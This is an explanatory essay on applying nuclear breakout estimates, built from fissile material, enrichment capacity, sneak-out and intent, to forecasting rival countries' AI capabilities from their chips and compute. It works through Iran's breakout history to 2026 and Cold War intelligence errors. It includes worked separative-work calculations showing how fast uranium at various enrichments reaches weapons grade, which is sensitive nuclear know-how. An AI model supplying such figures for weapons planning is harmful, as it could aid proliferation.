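# Fissile-material and breakout analogies in forecasting rivals' AI capabilities

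## What a breakout estimate is and why it is applied to AI

A breakout estimate is a forecast of how soon a state could have enough material for a nuclear bomb if it decided to make one. Governments want these forecasts to help them judge how soon a hostile state with a nuclear program could have the weapon. Some analysts now try to estimate how soon a rival country could match the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or build one more dangerous than any that exists. They do this by examining the rival's computer chips, much as nuclear analysts examine uranium.

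Governments have used breakout estimates most publicly for Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) collects the official figures. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment capacity and uranium stock so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By May 2025 Iran had gone well past those caps, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week." American and Israeli aircraft struck Iran's nuclear facilities the next month. The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, and President Trump named preventing an Iranian bomb as one of the aims that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026).

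Officials like the measure because it reduces a murky technical program to the length of time they would have to react. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) describes how the twelve-month figure became the yardstick for the whole 2015 deal. Supporters cited it as proof of success, and critics complained that it was "only" twelve months.

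### Why bomb forecasts start with the material

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The atoms of these substances split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons. If a large enough mass is squeezed together fast enough, this chain reaction causes an explosion. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235, which is too little for a bomb. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. To enrich uranium, a state turns it into a gas and spins it through centrifuges, which raise the share of uranium-235 a little at each pass. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors, and the state must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

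Both routes need large plants, which account for most of the effort. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) broke down the roughly $1.9 billion that the United States spent on its wartime bomb program through the end of 1945. Some 80 percent went to plants for producing fissile material, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A single enrichment plant, K-25 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost almost seven times as much as Los Alamos. Wellerstein uses the same point to explain why Germany was nowhere near a bomb. German physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but Germany never reached industrial production.

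Fissile material is also useful to forecasters because people can weigh it. States that have accepted full safeguards must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that this is the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. A forecaster who knows how much material a state has, how much it needs and how fast its centrifuges work can calculate when it could have enough for a bomb.

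That date is only when the state would have enough fissile material for a bomb. It must still turn the gas into metal, machine the metal into a core, and surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials estimated in 2022 that Iran would need about a year for these steps. In March 2023, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said "several months" without giving his assumptions. An Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 put the material at six months and the bomb at about two years. Politicians and journalists often confuse the two figures, which makes a threat that is a year or two away sound weeks away.

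### What it takes to build an AI model

The AI models that now worry governments are files of numbers called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Developers produce the weights through training, in which specialized chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model gets better at a task such as predicting the next word. Further rounds of training then make the model useful. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Inference also requires chips, but running one copy of the model takes far fewer than training it did.

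AI chips are costly and work in large groups. Developers house them by the thousand in data centers, which can cover the area of a football field and draw a great deal of electricity. The computing power they supply is usually called compute, and the compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on a chip. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) puts the growth in the compute behind leading models at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. It also describes the scaling laws that researchers have found in many areas of AI, under which a model's score on its training task improves predictably as compute rises. This regularity prompts the comparison with uranium. If it holds, forecasters can use a rival's compute to help estimate what models it can build. It is less clear how much this helps, since a better score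 at predicting words is not itself a military or scientific capability.

Besides compute, training needs data, algorithms (the methods for training a model on the data) and people who know how to combine them. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. This has no close counterpart in a bomb program, where a given design needs a fixed mass of uranium.

As of late 2026, the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese developers are some months behind. The best known of them abroad is DeepSeek, whose R1 model caused alarm in Washington in January 2025. The American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese.

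### Controlling AI and forecasting it

The comparison between chips and uranium comes mainly from people who want to control AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues devote an appendix to it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into yellowcake and centrifuges enrich it, while factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on the chips produces a model. Each chain has a stage that is slow, expensive and possible to monitor. They concede that the match is loose, because a chip does the processing and so resembles a centrifuge more than it does uranium. They want to show that governments could track chips as they track nuclear material. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk more concretely proposes a registry that would record the owner of every advanced AI chip, with the accounting of fissile material as one precedent.

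Other writers start from national security. In March 2025 the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that states threaten to sabotage one another's projects to build AI vastly smarter than humans, in order to deter a race to build it. A companion article in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, urged the United States to "treat AI chips more like uranium," with close records of where they go and powers to shut down smuggling routes.

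A third group draws on the IAEA itself. OpenAI's May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, which Quartz attributes to co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" to inspect any project above some threshold of capability or compute. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops a proposal for such an agency based on compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, with a draft treaty that would limit the FLOP in a training run and track chips to verify the limit. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the world's chemical weapons watchdog, cite nuclear weapons as a global risk that governments have managed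 before and want governments to do the same for AI.

All of these proposals bear on whether governments can control AI as they control nuclear material. Whether analysts can forecast a rival's AI progress as they forecast a bomb program is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. Sastry and colleagues do suggest using public information about the quantity of compute to estimate what AI capabilities various actors have now and will have later. But this is one item in their long list of uses for compute, and the uranium appendix argues for something else.

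Published model weights show how far the two questions can diverge. Sastry and colleagues regard them as a serious weakness in the analogy. A would-be bomb-maker who obtains a weapon design still has no uranium, whereas somebody who downloads a model's weights has skipped the training and its enormous compute bill. For a control regime built on chips this is close to fatal. For a forecaster it is almost convenient, because the rival has that capability on the day of the release and everyone knows the date. (Theft is another matter, since the thief has every reason to keep quiet.)

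Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, which makes it easier for a government to cut off a rival's supply. This helps a forecaster less, because sales records may show how many chips went to a country but not what the buyers did with them or who has them now.

Estimates for Iran were as precise as they were because IAEA inspectors had spent years counting centrifuges and measuring uranium. After the strikes of June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors, and the Congressional Research Service now describes the status of the program as unclear. No international agency inspects AI data centers in China or anywhere else. AI forecasters are therefore in roughly the same position as Iran forecasters after the inspectors left, but without years of earlier inspection records to use.

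### The parts of an estimate

For AI, breakout time would be the time a rival needs to reach a stated capability once it commits its resources. The core of the nuclear calculation is a division: the work still to do, over the rate at which the state can do it. (For uranium the work depends on how far the existing stock is already enriched.) Everything else in the estimate is a judgment about whether those figures are the right ones, when the clock starts and what stops it. The parts are these:

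1. Quantity needed. For the first bomb, analysts commonly take the IAEA's 25 kilograms, and the answer is sensitive to how many bombs they have in mind. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Timetable* (2020) gave Iran's 6,104 working centrifuges at least 2.3 months to produce fuel for one bomb and at least 3.5 years for five. In AI the quantity would be the compute that a given capability requires, and it varies enormously. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, by the reckoning of Heim and colleagues.

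2. Stock held. A state with partly enriched uranium has much of its work behind it: according to the Arms Control Association, enrichment to 20 percent is about nine-tenths of the effort of reaching 90. The AI counterpart is a count of the chips a rival already has, together with those it can make, buy, rent or smuggle in.

3. Hidden capacity. The one-year estimate for Iran assumed that Iran would use the facilities it had declared, although the US government thought secret ones more likely. Analysts call this second route sneak-out. The Wisconsin Project considered secret sites the main nuclear risk in Iran, and warned that with better centrifuges one might be no bigger than a hockey rink. A rival in AI could likewise keep a data center out of sight, or conceal what a visible one is for.

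4. Intent and allocation. Iran's breakout time fell from a year to under a week while US intelligence still judged, in 2025, that Iran was not building a bomb. The estimate measures what a state could do and is silent on whether it will. With AI there is the further difficulty that a country's chips belong to many owners and are busy with other work, much of it inference for paying customers. A forecaster has to guess how many of them a government or company would pull together for one project.

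5. Shortcuts. A state might buy or steal fissile material and so avoid producing it. An AI developer might steal another's weights or download open ones. It might also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation.

6. Outward signs. Inspectors' reports, satellite images and intercepted messages can tell analysts that a dash for the bomb has begun, and American officials have said they were confident of catching an Iranian attempt. What would give away an AI effort is less settled. Candidates include new power lines and cooling equipment at a data center, and the models that a rival chooses to release, with their scores on public tests.

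7. Milestone. Every forecast needs an event that would prove it right or wrong. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that the event in a breakout estimate is the accumulation of enough uranium gas for one bomb, which is some way short of a bomb that works. A nuclear test is at least hard to mistake for anything else. AI models improve by degrees, and two analysts who have agreed on a date may find that they had different capabilities in mind.

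## How nuclear breakout times are calculated

Calculating a breakout time takes only simple division once the analyst has settled the inputs, starting with the amount of uranium in a bomb.

### A bomb's worth of material

The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Moore corrects the common mistake of treating this amount as the minimum a bomb needs. The Arms Control Association notes that experienced nuclear states have built warheads with less, though it expects a beginner like Iran to need the full amount or more.

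For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms, half the IAEA's 8. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the IAEA's figures for both plutonium and uranium to about an eighth. According to Moore, the agency is slow to change because halving the plutonium figure would require it to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. The choice of figure matters to a forecaster because the work is directly proportional to the quantity, so half the uranium takes half the time to enrich.

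The plutonium calculation is simpler, since it involves no enrichment. The analyst divides 8 kilograms, the significant quantity for plutonium, by the amount the state's reactors make in a year, then adds the time needed to separate the plutonium from spent fuel. The 2015 deal required Iran to rebuild its reactor at Arak so that it would make less than a kilogram a year. At that rate a significant quantity would have taken more than eight years, and Iran had no separation plant, so nearly all the argument over Iran is about uranium.

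### Enrichment work

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). As SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* explains, the SWU is not a unit of energy. It expresses the effort of splitting a batch of uranium into a richer part and a poorer part:

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

F is the mass, in kilograms, of the feed, the uranium that goes into the centrifuges. P is the mass of the enriched product, and W is the mass of the waste, usually called tails, which still contains some uranium-235. xf, xp and xw are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, so 90 percent is 0.9, and ln is the natural logarithm. V, the value function, is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The formula adds the values of the product and tails and subtracts the value of the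 feed, which gives the value the plant has added by separating the isotopes.

Enrichment conserves the total mass of uranium, so F = P + W. It also conserves the mass of uranium-235, so F·xf = P·xp + W·xw. An analyst who has chosen the amount of product and the three concentrations can solve these equations for the amounts of feed and tails.

Suppose a state wants 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent and starts from natural uranium, which Energy Education's *Separative work unit* lists as 0.711 percent uranium-235. If it leaves 0.3 percent in the tails, it must feed in 6,067 kilograms and will discard 6,039. The work is 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,039 × 5.771 − 6,067 × 4.869, or about 5,400 SWU. If the state instead starts with uranium at 60 percent and leaves 20 percent in the tails, it needs only 48.65 kilograms of feed, and the work is 27.8 × 1.758 + 20.85 × 0.832 − 48.65 × 0.081, or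 about 62 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would finish the first job in about 13 months and the second in under five days.

Two intermediate cases, worked out in the same way, show how the time falls:

| Starting enrichment | Tails | Feed needed | Work | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 0.3% | 6,067 kg | 5,400 SWU | 13 months |
| 3.67% (limit under the 2015 deal) | 0.711% | 839 kg | 1,460 SWU | 3.5 months |
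| 20% | 5% | 158 kg | 260 SWU | 19 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | under 5 days |

Breakout time falls sharply as enrichment rises because most of the work is removing uranium-238, the common isotope, and a state does most of that early. In natural uranium, only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, so centrifuges starting from it have to process six tonnes. At 60 percent enrichment, they have 49 kilograms left to process. Making those 49 kilograms from natural uranium takes about 6,100 SWU, so the final 62 SWU are about 1 percent of the total.

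The two stages together take more than 5,400 SWU because the quick route discards 21 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent. Commercial plants face the same trade-off and can choose the concentration of their tails to balance the uranium they need against the enrichment work, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Enrichment Cost Optimizer* (2020). A state short of 60 percent uranium could lower its tails to 5 percent and use only 43 kilograms of feed, which would take about 86 SWU. The physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb test, put the calculation into a spreadsheet, which the Washington Institute, an American think tank, offers for trying other concentrations.

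Even a breakout estimate of five days may be too long. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) points out that a bomb-maker can use uranium enriched to 60 percent directly, and that 40 kilograms is enough for an implosion weapon. On that view, a state with that much already has a breakout time of zero.

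### The rate, and why experts disagree about it

A plant's capacity is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the SWU each delivers in a year. The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 IR-1s, its oldest model. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* treats one SWU a year as a reasonable average for each machine. At that rate, breakout from natural uranium would take a little under 13 months. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. About 940 SWU of work had already gone into that stock, which would have saved Iran about two months and leaves a rough estimate of ten to eleven months. Breakdowns and rearranging the centrifuges to reach higher enrichment would add time, so the official figure of at least a year looks about right.

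These allowances leave much room for dispute. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, writes that breakout time is "estimated rather than calculated," and that experts using the same numbers reach different estimates. They disagree about how efficient the centrifuges are, how long it takes to rearrange them, and what chemistry is needed to prepare the feed. Iran's newer centrifuges add to the uncertainty because they have a much shorter public record than the IR-1. The United States reportedly has its own IR-1s for testing its assumptions.

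Breakout estimates sometimes differ because analysts disagree about what to count. During the talks that led to the deal, Iran put forward a study with much longer breakout times than Western ones. The Institute for Science and International Security, whose own estimate was about two months, replied in *Iranian breakout study drastically underestimates time to nuclear weapon* that the Iranians had included only half of the centrifuges installed at Iran's two main plants. Iran presumably regarded the idle half as irrelevant. A worst-case estimate should clearly include them, since a state in a hurry would try to switch them on.

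Preparation time also matters more as the uranium stock becomes more enriched. Two weeks spent rearranging centrifuges hardly changes an estimate of 13 months, but it raises an estimate of five days to 19. Estimates of "a week" are therefore much less exact than they sound.

### Iran's figures from 2013 to 2026

Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges. It had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. The Arms Control Association puts its breakout time then at two to three months. The 2015 deal reduced both the number of centrifuges and the stockpile, and breakout time rose to about 12 months. A year after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, breakout time had fallen to three to six months, although Iran was still enriching to no more than 4.5 percent.

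Breakout time fell most steeply once Iran had uranium enriched to 60 percent. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and by May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was probably less than a week. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium when the bombing began that June. That is enough for nine bombs at 49 kilograms each, though the IAEA itself says ten.

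The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to State Department officials, returning to the deal's limits would no longer have kept Iran at least 12 months from a bomb's worth of material, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Shipping uranium abroad and dismantling machines does not remove the knowledge engineers have gained.

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges, by the Institute for Science and International Security's count. For the first time in more than 15 years, the institute then declined to publish a breakout estimate. It said an estimate would require "unsubstantiated speculation" about which centrifuges had survived and whether Iran could still get at its uranium.

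Inspectors have not been able to fill the gap. In June 2026 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or on its centrifuges. In February 2021 it had already lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The agency's latest report, from November, also raises concern about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

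American intelligence agencies still have an estimate, but it covers the time Iran would need both to enrich the uranium and to build a bomb. Sources described it in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* in May 2026. Before June 2025 the agencies put that time at around three to six months. After the strikes they put it at nine months to a year, and two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change that, partly because American attacks had focused on conventional forces. Israel's assessments have differed from Washington's, which CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes to different doctrines, assumptions and tolerance for risk. US and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

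### Sneak-out

A state that breaks out through its declared plants has to divert uranium while inspectors are monitoring them. The Wisconsin Project judged in 2020 that even a dash to a single bomb was impractical for Iran, because it would likely be detected and face retaliation before it succeeded. A secret plant avoids this problem, and Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's website, argues that the case for secrecy is stronger now that an attack has destroyed or damaged the known sites.

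A stock of already enriched uranium makes sneak-out far easier. Under ideal conditions, a plant would need about 250 IR-1 centrifuges to supply 62 SWU in three months, compared with more than 21,000 to do the same job from natural uranium in the same time. Before the deal, the IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* reported an estimate that a covert plant could take as little as one to two weeks, assuming very good centrifuges in the best possible arrangement.

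Iran would still have to get the uranium to the plant unnoticed. The IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the uranium, but cannot tell what the vehicles were doing. Another possible site is the Pickaxe Mountain complex near Natanz, which Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, list among the key sites that escaped attack in June 2025. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence that Iran is secretly making fissile material.

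In a sneak-out, warning time can also be shorter than breakout time. When a state diverts uranium from a declared plant, inspectors should notice near the start, so governments have most of the breakout time to act. If the plant is hidden, governments may find out only when the material is ready, however long it took to make.

### A minimum time and a forecast

A breakout time is a minimum because it assumes that the leaders have given the order and that everything goes well. A forecast would need to include how likely they are to give that order, and when, and allow for technical failure. Crisis Group complains that the usual estimates assume Iran would have none of the problems that its enrichment program had in the previous decade.

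In 2015 US intelligence thought that Iran would need a year to produce the material for a bomb (the breakout time) and a year for the remaining steps, but could do both at once, for a total of about one year. By 2025 breakout time had fallen by about 98 percent, to a week, but the estimated time to a bomb had fallen by only half to three-quarters, because enrichment was no longer the limiting step.

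A usable weapon takes even longer, since it has to be small and light enough for a missile. Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon, and testing its first bomb would leave it with none. Crisis Group therefore argues that Iran would need enough material for at least two bombs, which doubles the time. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) assumes that Iran would want at least five warheads.

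Critics say breakout time is misleading. In an article mocking Secretary of State John Kerry's "nuclear clock," the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2015) accepted the measure as convenient shorthand but denied that one bomb's worth of uranium was "a meaningful threshold" in a real attempt. The Arms Control Association worries that if politicians believe they must stop a state before it has enough material for a weapon, a short breakout time becomes an argument for bombing it, which may persuade the state that it needs one.

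The defense of breakout time is that it was designed for planning a response, not as a forecast. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the one-year goal was meant to allow time for an international response. For that purpose, governments want a worst-case estimate, because if they can detect a diversion and respond within the shortest time Iran could need, they can also respond in time if Iran takes longer. The Institute for Science and International Security made a similar point in *Response to Bulletin Iran article*, writing that Iran could build a crude weapon in about six months but that inspectors would catch it within a few weeks of diverting any uranium.

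This defense is sound but limited. The usual figure is not quite the worst case, because a secret plant, a bomb with less than 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or the direct use of 60 percent uranium could each shorten the time. Governments also used the figure for more than planning. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it had been "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically," and voters who heard "one year" could not reasonably be expected to know the conditions attached to it.

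From March 2022 to June 2025, Iran was about a week away from having enough material for a bomb. That estimate could have been correct throughout as a minimum time, since only producing the material faster would have disproved it. If it had been a forecast of when Iran would have the material, it would have been wrong by the end of the first month.

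## Which parts of nuclear forecasts proved right and which proved wrong

Iran has never built a bomb, so forecasts about it remain untested. Cold War forecasts are easier to judge. American analysts spent decades estimating how much uranium and plutonium the Soviet Union had, when it would first test a bomb and which countries would follow. The United States has since declassified many of those estimates, and Russian officials and historians have supplied many of the facts needed to check them. The errors are easiest to understand one component at a time, because analysts could estimate a plant's electricity use almost correctly and still be far wrong about how much uranium it produced.

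### Fissile material

In the 1950s Soviet enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, an older method than the centrifuge, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers. The pumps need a lot of electricity, and a plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so an analyst who knew the power supply could estimate the output. But much of the Soviet atomic industry was in the Urals, and the government treated the power grid there as a secret.

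Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA worked it out anyway. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an analyst who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, noticed a photograph in the Soviet magazine Ogonyok. It showed the control room of the Urals grid, with a wall diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph cut off the edges of the diagram.

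Reeves first recognized the Kama hydroelectric station, because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of how its lines connected. He then traced the lines from it to neighboring stations. He guessed that the dots on each panel stood for generators and checked this against two stations where British visitors had reported five and eight generators. Over the following months he drew on 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, and pictures taken by camera balloons. A Soviet anniversary book gave 102 miles as the length of a line running "to Sverdlovsk." Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and found that it led to Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the diffusion plant.

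In April 1959 he estimated the power supply of the Verkh-Neyvinsk diffusion plant at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, and put the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym at 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his estimate for the diffusion plant was about 10 percent too high. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the reactor estimate went unchecked. A later CIA photographic study, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, found about 6,500 megawatts of capacity in the whole region.

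To estimate uranium production from a plant's power supply, analysts also needed to know the plant's efficiency, which they could not get from the photograph. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, American analysts in 1965 had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering Soviet diffusion plants but were very unsure how much enrichment the plants produced. American plants used roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that rate, 1,000 megawatts would produce about 3.5 million SWU a year. Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011) puts the plant's real capacity at about 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962. An analyst who assumed American efficiency would have overstated production by a factor of two to four.

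Early estimates of the total Soviet stock were poor. In the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), analysts called enrichment capacity one of the most serious gaps in their knowledge and used an average of several courses the Soviets might have taken. The estimates had improved by 1961. According to Nonproarchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an estimate from that year put the Soviet stock at 76 tons of weapon-grade uranium by mid-1961 and projected 285 tons by mid-1966.

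Podvig's dates and capacities for each plant allow a rough check. If capacity grew steadily between those dates, the plants had done about 13 million SWU of work by mid-1961, enough for about 65 tons, and about 39 million by mid-1966, enough for about 190 tons. On that assumption, the estimate of the existing stock was less than 20 percent too high, which is respectable for an estimate of a secret program. The five-year projection was about 50 percent too high.

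Later public estimates erred in the opposite direction and were too low. Before 1993, the best figures for Russia's highly enriched uranium were 500 to 600 tons, according to NUKEM Market Report's *A view from the top*. That year the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, confirmed a stock of more than 1,250 tons. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads, 12,000 more than most people had believed.

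Estimates of fissile-material stocks became more precise only slowly as more information was disclosed. The Soviet Union stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1988, yet the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) still estimated Russia's 2008 stocks at 950 tons of highly enriched uranium and 145 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, with an uncertainty of at least 30 percent either way. Using a fuller history of the plants, Podvig later estimated total production of highly enriched uranium at 1,250 tons, plus or minus 120, with about 760 tons left in 2010.

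The worst error about material was underestimating the Soviet supply of uranium ore. A State Department note of July 1949 records the view that mines then in use would give the Soviet Union about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957, and that the deposits in Saxony, in eastern Germany, would run out in about a year. By early 1954 the CIA thought that East Germany alone had already yielded between 10,000 and 15,000 tons. The ore was so poor that only a vast amount of hand sorting could explain the output. The analysts had probably counted only ore worth mining by American standards, but Stalin's government was willing to mine much poorer ore.

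Forecasts of the arsenal also used the ore estimate. In 1948 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have at most 50 bombs in 1955. In 1954 it thought the Soviets could have 390 by mid-1955 if they put their material into 40-kiloton weapons.

### Competence and the first Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) had given mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. Analysts repeated the 1953 date on August 24, 1949, five days before the test, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

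The error in the earliest possible date is more serious than the four-year error in the most probable date. Bad luck can produce a four-year error in a most probable date, but the earliest possible date was supposed to be a limit, and the Soviets beat it by ten months. According to the State Department note, military planners used these estimates and wanted to be safe, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their problems fairly quickly.

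The analysts had also identified a physical bottleneck. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, either very pure graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. American intelligence had good evidence of a large Soviet heavy-water program. The analysts reasoned that if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, their stock of it would be "the absolutely limiting factor," and they could not produce enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The analysts had heard no rumors of Soviet reactor-grade graphite, but they did not rule it out. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the CIA did not know the Soviets had chosen a graphite reactor. The heavy-water figures may have been accurate, but the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from the graphite reactor.

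Americans also misjudged what Soviet managers could do. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected a Soviet bomb in 20 years, and that President Truman thought it would never come. In 1948 the CIA was filling gaps in its evidence with American, British and Canadian experience, which left little room to judge Soviet competence. It had also heard that in the summer of 1947 the Soviet leadership was seriously worried by the lack of progress, which must have made a late date look more plausible.

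By 1954 the analysts had changed their minds. They credited espionage and German technicians with a substantial part in Soviet progress, but they also judged Soviet research highly competent and noted that in several respects it did not follow Western practice. That judgment undercuts the method used in 1948. The CIA's own priorities were also partly to blame. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, points out that the CIA office responsible was so absorbed in Soviet intentions in general that the bomb became a marginal part of its work.

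A forecast date can also be right when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In April 1962, American agencies expected China's first test to come after 1963, perhaps several years after, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962). China tested in October 1964, which fit the forecast. But China's first bomb used enriched uranium, and the analysts had seen no sign of uranium enrichment and expected no weapon-grade uranium from the suspected plant at Lanzhou before 1965.

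### Hidden capacity

The Soviet government put its main nuclear plants in ten closed cities that were left off maps. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, urged Stalin's security chief to move the first plutonium complex beside a lake so that it would not need cooling towers, which would have given off visible steam. These precautions delayed detection, but the plants were enormous, and according to Bukharin, US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center for producing fissile material by 1965. It seems to have overlooked some institutes and factories for other warhead parts, which were in ordinary cities and had no distinctive features.

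American intelligence found the Soviet enrichment plants but did not detect the centrifuges inside them. The Soviets started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and began industrial-scale operation in 1964. That year, American analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviets had built so much diffusion capacity. A top-secret American review from September 1969, summarized in Nonproarchive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), still treated Soviet centrifuge work as speculative. The Soviets had protected the secret by keeping quiet even when an Austrian engineer who had worked on the project patented the design in the West.

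Podvig estimates that centrifuges did about 70 percent of all Soviet enrichment work up to 1988. Centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion needs, so estimating enrichment from power lines, which had worked well in the Urals, would have grown steadily more misleading. This may partly explain why outsiders put the uranium stock at half its real size, though public estimators lacked other information too. A forecaster who estimates a rival's AI capacity from power lines runs a similar risk if the rival finds a way to do more with each megawatt.

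Iraq came close to a bomb while under international inspection. IAEA inspectors checked the sites and material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large program built partly around electromagnetic separation, a method so wasteful that the United States had given it up after the Second World War. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributes the failure to an inspection system that was designed around declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The discovery led governments to strengthen inspections greatly. Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest version of the new system, although not every country has accepted it.

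### Intent

Eleven years later, in October 2002, most American intelligence agencies made the opposite error about Iraq. They judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding the nuclear program and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped him. Their physical evidence was high-strength aluminum tubes, which most of them took for centrifuge parts but which were for rockets. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that the program had ended in 1991. The agencies had missed a real program before, which probably made them readier to see one in ambiguous purchases.

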